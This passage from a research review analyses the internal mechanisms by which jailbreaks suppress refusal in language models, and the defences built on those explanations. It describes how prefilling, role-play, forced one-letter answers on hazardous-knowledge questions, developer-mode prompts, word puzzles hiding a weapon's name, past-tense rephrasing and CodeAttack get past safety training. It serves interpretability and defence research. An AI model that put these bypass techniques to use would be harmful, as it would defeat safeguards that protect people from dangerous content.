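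The safety heads do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether requests were harmful while changing the strength of these heads. Disabling the heads reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, disabling them made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold lowered recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%. The researchers infer that the heads help Llama 2 recognise harm and help Qwen2.5 carry out refusals, and that amplifying them in Qwen2.5 pushes the model so strongly towards refusal that it no longer answers the question properly. Other studies also find that harm and refusal are separate signals, so "safety against continuation" may describe two different conflicts, one involving harm recognition and the other involving refusal.

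The experiments scored only the first 32 tokens of each reply, so a reply that starts to comply and then refuses would probably count as a success. They did not include role-play or optimised-suffix attacks.

### An instruction to answer with one letter

Forced answer formats offer a cleaner case because the competing behaviour is simple. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also tested them on open versions of the questions, rewritten without the options. Over repeated runs, Llama refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen3 about 1%. In the multiple-choice version, the models almost always chose a letter, even for questions they usually refused in open form.

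The options do not cause this. On questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the probability that its first token would start a refusal was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but no instruction on the answer's form. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter lowered that probability to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. A sentence that just described the task as multiple choice left much of the refusal in place. The effect was the same for three wordings of the instruction, and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's turn.

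To see when the model settles on a token, the researchers used a method called the tuned lens. For each layer l, it learns a matrix A_l and a vector b_l that translate the residual stream after that layer, h_l, into a prediction of the next token:

p_l = softmax(U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last vector into token scores. The table gives the layers in which each prediction develops.

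| Event | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely, multiple choice | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Refusal token builds up, open question | 11–25 | 16–35 |
| Layer used to measure the refusal direction | 11 | 16 |

With the letter instruction, the refusal token stayed near zero in every layer. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the model takes a fast route to the letter that pre-empts refusal, which builds up more slowly.

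The layer windows only partly support this idea of a race. Refusal starts to build up in layer 11 of Llama when the question is open, four layers before the letter becomes likely in the multiple-choice version. If committing to a letter stopped the refusal, some refusal should appear in those four layers and then fade. But the refusal signal is already weaker at layer 11 in the multiple-choice version. There, the activations for mostly refused questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of only about 0.035 to 0.038, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 in open form. Harmless questions scored about 0.03 and a reference set of harmful prompts about 0.34. So the instruction seems to weaken the refusal signal before the letter becomes likely, as refusal suppression predicts. However, the tuned lens might miss an earlier commitment to some letter if the model has not yet worked out which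 one.

The refusal signal could also be weak because the model represents choosing a letter in an exam as harmless. Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure harm separately. They read Llama's refusal signal at the token that closes the user's turn, where harm and refusal are hard to tell apart, so the attack could still be suppressing the model's representation of harm.

The researchers tested for a causal link by disabling the heads that contribute most to the scores of the four answer letters. With ten of these heads disabled in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from about 0.007 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Despite the sevenfold increase, the model is still very unlikely to refuse, and 0.05 is only a tenth of the refusal token's probability without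 the format instruction. Token probabilities must also sum to one, so lowering the probability of the letters raises that of every other token, even if the refusal signal hasn't changed.

The heads are also in about layers 24 to 31, long after the refusal signal has failed to form. They help write the letter, but they can't cause a loss at layer 11.

The evidence from Qwen3 is weaker still. The similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero in both formats, and the model refused so few open questions that the comparison used groups of 40 and 27. Disabling the letter heads reduced the probability of the letter much less, and the refusal token did not return. The researchers limit their causal claim to Llama.

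### Refusal at the end of a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model's own text may affect it the way a wrapper affects other models. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the model's reasoning. In poorly aligned models, such as small Qwen and Llama models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, the probe's refusal score rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request and then levelled off. It fell abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed template tokens that close the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no fall there.

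In the researchers' interpretation, the model intends to refuse until its refusal is suppressed at the last moment. But they trained the probe to separate harmful prompts that the model refused from harmless prompts that it answered, so the score mixes harm with refusal. The plateau may show only that the model has detected the harm, and the fall may mark the first token at which the refusal signal has to form. The researchers also trained the probe on the final token only, so its readings at earlier tokens are less certain.

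Yin and colleagues then scored each attention head by passing its output alone through the probe:

score = w · (output of the head) + b

where w and b are the probe's learned weights. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Before the edit it was 32.0% for the Llama-based model and 31.2% for the Qwen-based one on JailbreakBench.

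This supports competition more directly than the letter study does, because the researchers selected heads specifically for writing against refusal. However, 3% of the heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is about 30 heads, ten times as many as Chowdhury and colleagues swapped. Yin and colleagues limited the number because disabling many heads can make the model's output collapse, and a broken reply would count as harmless. They also warn that other parts of a model can compensate for a disabled head, which would make its contribution look smaller than it is.

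A different test suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the refusal score fell less and the model refused more often.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found a similar effect by switching off reasoning in four Qwen3 models. The table shows the percentage of plain harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

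| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1 | 7.4 |

Reasoning made these models less safe, but in Conley and Chang's tests it made Grok 4.1 Fast more resistant to multi-turn attacks. The effect may depend on what a model has learned to do with its reasoning, rather than on the extra text itself.

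When reasoning is off, Qwen3's template still contains an empty reasoning section. Yan and colleagues found that some heads in Qwen3-4B attend strongly to this section when the model is about to refuse, but elsewhere when reasoning is on. Disabling these heads lowered the refusal signal more than disabling random heads. With reasoning on, the signals for refused and answered requests overlapped, although the model's vectors still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This again looks like refusal is suppressed while the harm signal stays intact.

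The researchers also disabled individual MLP neurons associated with refusal. This raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average, while disabling random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons, so the neurons that support refusal also seem to support reasoning. Yan and colleagues argue that training in mathematics therefore interferes with safety. Their argument concerns competition for the model's limited parts during training, and the result does not show that two signals compete while the model processes a prompt.

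### Competition as a cause of refusal suppression

The effects of these edits are real but vary widely in size, partly because the edits do different things. Disabling a head removes its output, while swapping also inserts the output the head produces for a prompt that the model is more likely to refuse. The 56-point effect in the role-play study may therefore come partly from restoring a refusal signal, not only from removing the scenario's influence. The reverse swap had a 20.5-point effect, which suggests that the heads' direct push towards compliance is smaller. In the study of continuation heads, where the researchers only disabled heads, the effect was between 5 and 14 points.

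In most of these attacks, competition between behaviours can't be an alternative explanation to refusal suppression, because the refusal signal is already weak before the reply begins. Under role-play, little of the difference between harmful and benign requests reaches the answer-start tokens. In the letter study, the refusal signal is low from layer 11, and in poorly aligned reasoning models it falls before the answer. If another behaviour prevails in these cases, it does so by keeping refusal from forming.

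The evidence that competition causes this loss is strongest for the reasoning models, where the heads that Yin and colleagues disabled directly lower the probe's refusal score. For role-play, the three heads in layer 15 change whether the model answers, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not show that they do so by lowering the score at the answer-start tokens. For the letter instruction, the disabled heads come too late to be the cause.

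Prefilled answers are different because they leave the vectors at the answer-start tokens unchanged, so the refusal signal must have formed there. Something at the later tokens then overrides it or lets it fade. The continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found are a plausible part of the cause. Competing computation could help explain these attacks, while refusal suppression at the answer-start tokens can't. But Deng and colleagues did not track the refusal signal through the prefilled words. To settle whether the heads override the signal or weaken it, an experiment could disable them while holding the signal at its value during the attack. If the model refused, the signal had been strong enough to cause refusal, but the heads had overridden it. If the model still complied, the heads would matter mainly because they weaken the signal.

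## Evidence from features that explain a single jailbreak

Most studies of jailbreaks average over many prompts, and an average can describe a pattern that no single prompt has. Suppose an attack lowers the harm signal by 4 on half of the requests and lowers the refusal signal by 4 on the other half. On average both signals fall by 2, as if the attack weakened both on every request. Kumar and Ahuja propose local explanations, which avoid this problem because each one covers a single successful jailbreak. They also want each explanation to be small enough for a person to understand.

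Explaining a single jailbreak requires a list of concepts that might have changed, and researchers usually take the list from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They can then change the strength of one feature and leave the rest alone.

### Features behind refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that make Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse. They started with features whose directions are similar to the refusal direction, estimated each one's effect on the first token of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest effects.

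The researchers repeated the search for seven categories of harm and found 7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama that appeared in every category. Weakening these shared features stopped refusals much more often than weakening the features specific to one category, even on requests from that category. They call the shared features refusal features and the others harm features. Weakening the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Changing a random set with 100 times as many features lowered it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

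This is good evidence that the harm features help to activate the refusal features. It is less certain that the "harm features" represent harm, because the researchers chose them for being specific to a category. A feature for weapons in general would qualify even if it were just as active on a question about military history.

Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests that had been reworded to look harmless and had GPT-4o rewrite them as openly harmful ones. They kept the requests whose open version the model refused. The table shows how much less active the features were on the disguised requests than on the open ones.

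| Model | Reply to the disguised request | Fall in refusal features (%) | Fall in harm features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmful answer | 73 | 49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | No harmful answer | 18 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answer | 40 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No harmful answer | 10 | 5 |

In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as much when the jailbreak succeeded. The harm features barely changed in Llama, which fits refusal suppression. In Gemma they fell by half, mostly at the answer-start tokens, so harmfulness suppression may also contribute in that model. The models refused only 38% (Gemma) and 42% (Llama) of the rewritten requests, so the comparison leaves out most of the jailbreaks.

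Yeo and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on plain harmful and harmless requests, using the whole residual-stream vector. In Llama, it classified 97% of the successful jailbreaks as harmful, while a probe that used only the refusal features classified 66% of them as harmless. This again suggests that the harm signal survives while the refusal signal does not. But the test set contained no harmless requests, so the ordinary probe may classify almost everything as harmful.

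### Features that activate only when others fail

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, studied the same two models and concluded that some refusal features stay dormant until the model loses others, and then take over. For each harmful request, they searched for a set of features whose removal makes the model answer. Many of the features they found were inactive on that request, including 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. Removing an inactive feature should change nothing, but when the researchers left these features out of the edit, the number of requests answered, out of 861, fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

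The evidence from Llama is weaker than these figures suggest. After the edit, 74% of the dormant features became active on tokens before the request, nearly always on the token that marks the start of the text. The vector at that token is the same for every request, so features that activate there can't be detecting harm in a particular request, and their activation may be a side effect of the edit. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large. In Gemma, the dormant features activated on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity on the start token. Strengthening these features made Gemma describe meditation as harmful or refuse to discuss it, so they do influence refusal.

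If any one of several features is enough to make a model refuse, a successful jailbreak has to suppress all of them, but restoring just one can bring the refusal back. The smallest repair may therefore be much smaller than the change the attack made, and it may explain only part of why the jailbreak worked.

### Features found from one word of the prompt

Features can also differ from prompt to prompt. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) took 265 harmful prompts in 14 categories and identified the tokens in each prompt that best matched the harmful ideas in an unsafe reply. They then amplified small groups of the features active on those tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Starting from the single best-matching token worked about as well as starting from all the matching tokens.

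After amplification, 17.4% of replies were more harmful than the model's ordinary reply, as judged by another language model. The figure was 6.0% when the researchers amplified the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts. They conclude that most of the features are specific to the prompt.

The study did not test random features at the same steering strength as a control, and *The Rogue Scalpel* found that random vectors can make models answer some harmful requests. Some of the effective features had labels such as weather forecasts and graphics code, which are hard to connect with harm. The model seems to be the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no refusal training, and steering had little effect on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The prompts were not jailbreaks, so the results show which features can increase harm when a researcher amplifies them, but not which ones an attack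 changes.

### The smallest change that restores refusal

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, starts from a jailbreak that worked and the same request without the jailbreak, which the model refused. In a layer the researchers choose, it searches for a short list of feature changes that makes the model refuse the jailbreak too.

1. They match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request. The answer-start tokens match one to one.
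2. They run both prompts and measure how far apart the predictions for the first token of the reply are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. For every token and every feature, they estimate how much the divergence would change if that feature had the value it has in the plain request.
4. They make the single change with the largest estimated reduction.
5. They recompute the estimates on the changed model state and repeat from step 3, stopping when refusal returns or after 20 changes.

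Testing every possible change directly would take far too long, so step 3 uses a first-order estimate, which treats the divergence as a straight line near the current state. For token i and a feature with direction v, it is

d(i, v) = (g_i · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v)

Here h_plain and h_jailbreak are the residual-stream vectors at the matched tokens, and g_i is the gradient of the divergence with respect to the jailbreak's vector at token i. If a harmful-request feature has the value 0.5 in the jailbreak and 2.0 in the plain request, and the divergence falls by 0.6 for each unit the feature rises, the estimated change in divergence is −0.6 × 1.5 = −0.9. If a code feature on another token has the value 1.8 in the jailbreak and 0.3 in the plain request, and the divergence rises by 0.4 per unit, the estimate is 0.4 × (−1.5) = −0.6. LOCA would change the harmful-request feature first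 because its estimated reduction is larger. That change may alter the effect of the code feature, so LOCA has to recompute the estimates.

The change has the same form as Marshall and colleagues' corrected ablation, applied along v, with the plain request's value as the reference point.

Kumar and Ahuja tested four models on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' dataset. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak, which left 225 pairs for Llama.

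| Model | Layer from which refusal generally returned | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 9 |

Two earlier methods, including that of Yeo and colleagues, often failed to restore refusal after 20 changes. Both average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at the start. LOCA performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed either its token-specific estimates or its recomputation, so these steps probably explain its advantage over the earlier methods. The earlier methods were designed to find features that control refusal in general, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them.

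The first-order estimate also seems adequate. Over 28,000 changes in Llama, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in divergence was 0.81. The largest errors were in layer 3, the earliest layer tested.

### Where the changes fall

In Llama's early layers, most of the changes LOCA selected were at the tokens of the user's message. In the middle layers, more of them were at the answer-start tokens, and those within the message were more often at punctuation. This fits the view that the model gathers information about the request in early layers and later forms the refusal signal at the answer-start tokens. Punctuation tokens can carry part of that information, so a study of only the answer-start tokens may miss some of it.

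Kumar and Ahuja describe a case in which an AutoDAN prompt told Llama to act in a special developer mode, and Llama then answered a request about acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. Raising a feature normally active after harmful requests, at an answer-start token, cut the divergence to 0.77. Lowering a feature normally active in requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark, cut it to 0.04. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak weakened a refusal concept and also made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

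This explanation combines refusal suppression with something closer to harmfulness suppression. The refusal part is well supported because the feature's label matches its effect. The programming part relies on a label and on the researchers' reading of the prompt, and the code feature might instead reflect the prompt's unusual layout.

Restoring refusal on the same prompt took five changes in layer 3, and these are harder to interpret. One change lowered a feature with no clear pattern, on a word in an instruction to make up answers where knowledge is missing. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the model treated inventing this information as harmless, but nothing about the feature supports that. The final change raised a feature that is most active on harmless questions, yet it brought back refusal. They acknowledge that they probably misread this feature, and report that interpreting early layers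 was slow and error-prone.

### What LOCA leaves uncertain

LOCA measures success by the first token of the reply, which is a problem when a successful jailbreak begins with the same word as a refusal. This was true of about 10% of the successful jailbreaks in Llama and 5.5% in Gemma 2. In some of them the model opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, so the two predictions were already close and LOCA had little to correct. On 50 Llama prompts, Kumar and Ahuja also used a classifier to judge the full replies after all 20 changes, and LOCA still stopped more jailbreaks than the earlier methods.

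LOCA worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the message at random. If each change reversed what the jailbreak had done to a particular word, the choice of matching word should matter. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a plain harmful request carry similar safety information, so copying from any of them works. If so, the changes may add a general sign of harm that the jailbreak never removed from that particular place.

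The evaluation also doesn't include harmless requests inside the same jailbreak, and the changes might make the model refuse those too, as some of Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play edits did. LOCA's changes are therefore sufficient to restore refusal, but they may not identify what caused the jailbreak to succeed. The search is also greedy, choosing the best single change at each step, so a different, equally short list of changes may also restore refusal.

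### Attribution graphs

LOCA identifies features that matter but doesn't show how one leads to another. An attribution graph is meant to show these links. It depends on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a version of the model whose steps are features.

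To make the links calculable, researchers run the model on one prompt and hold the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is then

A(s, t) = a_s × w(s, t)

where a_s is the strength of s and w(s, t) is the weight of the connection. Suppose a weapon feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a harmful-request feature, while an asking-for-instructions feature has strength 3 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2. If the harmful-request feature needs a total above 2.5, both are necessary to activate it. A prompt that prevents the model from combining the two could therefore avoid refusal even though the model represents both.

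### A production model that refused too late

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They studied a prompt that hides the name of a weapon in a word puzzle, asks how to make the weapon and demands an immediate answer. The model solved the puzzle, gave brief information about the weapon and then refused to go further.

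When asked plainly, the model refused. In the graph, features for the weapon led to features for making it, then to harmful-request features, and then to the first word of the refusal. Under the jailbreak, the features changed as the reply progressed.

| Point in the reply | Active features | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | Separate features for individual letters, none for the weapon | Spelled out the word |
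| Just after the word | Features for the weapon and for a request for instructions, but only weak harmful-request features | Began to explain |
| After it restated the request | Features for making the weapon, at about 80% of their strength in the plain request | Finished the sentence |
| Start of the next sentence | Harmful-request features and features for a new sentence | Refused |

Surprisingly, the model did not refuse immediately after writing the word, when its own text already named the weapon. Lindsey and colleagues proposed that it had not yet combined the weapon with the request to make it. They tested this by activating a feature for making the weapon at that point, at ten times the strength it reached later. Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating general features for the weapon's name never made refusal the most likely reply,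 and raised its probability to 6% at most. This is good evidence that the model had not yet combined the two, although such a strong edit is a crude test.

Once the model had restated the request, it represented the harm but was still likely to continue, with about a 5% chance at one point of switching to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found that the pressure to stay grammatical and consistent was strong until the sentence or clause ended. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety.

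The researchers could only partly confirm the role of the new sentence. When they switched off the new-sentence features and held attention fixed, the model mostly refused directly, but it went on complying when they let attention respond to the edit. The features therefore seem to matter mainly through their effect on attention, an effect the graphs don't explain.

A single jailbreak can thus have different causes at different tokens. At the answer-start tokens, the model did not represent the harm. This resembles harmfulness suppression, except that the puzzle prevented the harm signal from forming. By the middle of the sentence, the harm signal was present, but the model's learned habit of finishing sentences outweighed it, as competing computation predicts. Two studies that measured this prompt at different tokens could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about why it worked.

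### A refusal for a different reason

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later examined a nearly identical prompt that failed. It spelled out the weapon's name, and the researchers expected the model to refuse it more readily than the puzzle but less readily than the plain request. Instead, the model refused it even more readily than the plain request. The graph contained no features specifically for making the weapon. When the researchers asked how to detect such a weapon, the model still refused, although it answered the same harmless question when the puzzle hid the name.

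The refusal thus did not depend on the harmful part of the request. The model may have refused because its safety training included similar spelled-out prompts, but the researchers found no direct evidence for this. In the graph, the refusal traced back mostly to error nodes, which represent the model activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce. After opening with a refusal, the model completed the sentence by naming a harmful act that the user hadn't asked about.

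These results are informal, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them as preliminary. They also show that feature labels can mislead. Some features seemed specific to making weapons, but on more varied prompts they were just as active on usernames and computer code containing the weapon's name.

Anthropic estimated that interpreting each graph of this kind takes a few hours of human work, even for prompts with only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes, so the jailbreak they describe may not be typical.

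Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, automated the comparison by building paired graphs for 30 prompts on Llama 2 7B. Attack success correlated with how much the strongest routes through the graph changed under attack (r = 0.46), but not with the number of suppressed features (r = −0.13). Removing the three most important features stopped none of the four successful attacks. The researchers infer that these attacks depend on many routes rather than on single features. But four successes are very few, and much of the difference between the graphs may come from the topic, because each pair compares a harmful prompt with a harmless one, such as a question about cooking.

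### Whether local explanations replace global ones

One well-documented exception is enough to refute the claim that a global explanation covers every jailbreak. The Haiku case is such an exception to the idea that jailbreaks completely suppress the model's representation of harmfulness, because the model continued its sentence after features for making the weapon had become active. One case cannot show how common such exceptions are.

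Local and global explanations mostly describe different stages of the same process. Yeo and colleagues found that a small set of refusal features serves all seven categories of harm, and more than 60% of them also appeared among the important features of individual prompts. LOCA's changes in the middle layers are concentrated at the answer-start tokens, where global studies find the refusal signal. Cheng and colleagues' finding that dissimilar steering vectors act through nearly the same connections is also consistent with a shared late stage. A global explanation can be correct about this stage even if the refusal signal fails to form for different reasons in different prompts. In the firearms case, LOCA found both a weak refusal feature, which a global explanation would predict, and a code feature, which it would not.

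It is harder to establish how much the earlier causes differ across prompts, because Kumar and Ahuja report how many changes each model needed but not how often the same features recur. If the same few features explained most jailbreaks, the local explanations would together form a global one.

Counting features would not settle whether two jailbreaks succeed for the same reason either. Prakash and colleagues note that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. They also found that the harm categories on which features were active matched the categories that human annotators assigned only 13% of the time. An autoencoder may also split one concept among several features, so two jailbreaks can have no features in common and still succeed for the same reason.

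## Evidence from defences built on each explanation

Several research groups have built defences on explanations of jailbreaks, training the model or editing its internal state to resist the change thought to make the attack work. Each defence also tests its explanation. For instance, if attacks work by weakening the refusal signal, a model that can refuse without that signal should resist them, including attacks that the researchers did not use to build the defence. It should also still answer harmless requests.

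### Why a successful defence is weak evidence

If a defence restores what an attack supposedly breaks and the attack still works, that is evidence against the explanation. A successful defence is weaker evidence for the explanation, because it may have worked for another reason.

A defence may work by pushing the model towards refusal in general. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5. The signal is 9 for a plain harmful request, 3 for the same request under attack, 1 for most harmless requests and 4 for harmless ones that sound dangerous. A defence that adds 3 to every prompt raises the attacked request to 6, so the model refuses it, whatever caused the drop from 9 to 3. Most harmless requests rise only to 4 and are still answered, but those that sound dangerous rise to 7 and are refused. Researchers check for this with test sets such as XSTest, which contains harmless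 questions with alarming wording.

A defence may also block attacks by recognising their wording. If most persona prompts in its training data are attacks, it can learn to block persona prompts without affecting the mechanism that makes the attacks work. Ordinary harmless test questions don't reveal this because they contain no personas. Testing for it requires harmless requests inside the same persona wrapper, which Chowdhury and colleagues used to show that some role-play repairs cause unwanted refusals.

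Finally, many tests use a fixed set of attacks. Passing such a test shows that the defence blocks those prompts, but an attacker who knows about the defence may find others that work.

### Training without the refusal direction

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, claim that attacks share one mechanism, the removal of the refusal direction. They applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For the successful jailbreaks, they measured how each attack shifted the model's vector at the last token of the user's turn. In all three models, the average shift aligned much more closely with the direction opposite refusal than with a random direction.

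They then reran the successful prompts with the refusal signal reset to its average for plain harmful requests. The success rate of all four attacks fell sharply. This is better evidence than ordinary steering, because the edit keeps the signal within its normal range. But the researchers reran only harmful prompts, so we don't know whether the same edit makes the model refuse harmless requests inside those attacks. They also built the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, at a token where harm and refusal are hard to separate, so the result is consistent with either harmfulness suppression or refusal suppression.

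Their defence, ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while the direction is missing. Training minimises

L = − p E[log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)] − (1 − p) E[log P(refusal | harmful request)] − E[log P(helpful answer | harmless request)]

where E is an average over the training data and p is the probability that the training removes the direction for a given harmful request. The direction changes as the model learns, so the researchers recomputed it every four steps. The finished model runs without any edit.

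As a control, they trained the same models on the same data with p = 0, which is plain refusal training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over three automated judges.

| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten templates | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
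| Llama 3 8B, plain refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B, plain refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
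| Gemma 7B, plain refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

Plain refusal training did little against GCG in any model, while ReFAT cut the attack's success by more than half. All three objections are fairly weak here. The ReFAT models answered about as many harmless XSTest questions as the models with plain refusal training, and MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals, so a general push towards refusal can't explain the result. (The training data included other XSTest questions, which makes that test easier to pass.) The models can't have learned to recognise the attacks' wording, because the training used no attack prompts. GCG and PAIR search for a prompt that works on the particular model, so they adapt to the defended model, though not to the design of the defence.

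The evidence is weaker for the other two attacks, AutoDAN and the handwritten templates. Both succeeded less often on the original Llama than plain requests did. On Gemma, plain refusal training worked as well as ReFAT against the templates.

Another result counts against the claim of a single mechanism. Yu and colleagues tested a method that disturbs the model's input vectors during training and does not use the refusal direction. It cut GCG's success rate to 11.8% in Llama and 14.9% in Gemma, about as much as ReFAT did. Yet the trained models still gave harmful answers to 36.5% and 64.4% of requests when the researchers removed the refusal direction. Either this training stops suffixes from weakening the refusal signal, or suffixes work partly by other means.

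Some GCG prompts that still defeated ReFAT led the model to answer in another language or in slang. The researchers suggest that a refusal direction computed from ordinary English instructions misses part of what supports refusal in such contexts. This is plausible, since Ifebi and colleagues found that models represent harm along different directions in different languages.

### Tying the harm signal to refusal

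*HARC* found that attacks can weaken the harm signal, the refusal signal or both. Its defence trains the model to produce both signals whenever a request is harmful. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the vector at the last token of the message and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the similarity between the vector at the last answer-start token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the training adds the penalty

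max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level. If m were 0.5, a prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would have a penalty of 0 + 0.4, and training would raise its refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty is larger the further either signal rises above zero. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply.

The formula doesn't link the two signals directly, so the link has to develop because both rise on the same prompts. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, and DAN and PAIR prompts moved close to plain harmful requests. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

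| Model and training | PAIR | Persuasion | Layered fiction | CodeAttack | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coupled signals | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 74.8 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.0 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
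| Qwen2.5 7B, coupled signals | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced PAIR's success about as much as the new method did, so the large fall under PAIR is not evidence for the explanation. The coupled models' main advantages were that they refused far fewer harmless questions and, in Qwen, resisted persuasion better. But these gains may not come from the coupling, because the method also trains the model to keep its original predictions on harmless requests. Ordinary fine-tuning does not do this, and it is the part of the training with the largest weight.

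The failure against CodeAttack is more informative. *HARC* reports that CodeAttack prompts have almost no harm or refusal signal, so the training has nothing to strengthen. After training, these prompts still resembled harmless ones internally, and the attack's success rate fell by only 6 to 8 percentage points. Harmfulness suppression predicts both results for this attack. Another training method, RepBend, cut CodeAttack's success rate in Qwen to 2.5%, but the model then refused every harmless question in XSTest.

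But ordinary fine-tuning also failed against CodeAttack, so the failure is not specific to the coupling. In Llama 3.1 70B, the coupling cut the attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%. A larger model might represent more of the harm hidden in code, or the training might do more than strengthen an existing signal. The researchers tested no attacks designed against their method.

### Rescaling the heads behind one attack

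Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, started from a single weakness. Models that refuse a harmful request sometimes answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense, perhaps because it then resembles a question about history. The researchers compared requests for which the rephrasing worked with requests that the model refused in both tenses, and looked for attention heads that mattered only in the first group.

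Disabling these heads lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, while disabling randomly chosen heads lowered it by 1 or 2. The heads therefore contribute to the attack, but most of its successes do not depend on them.

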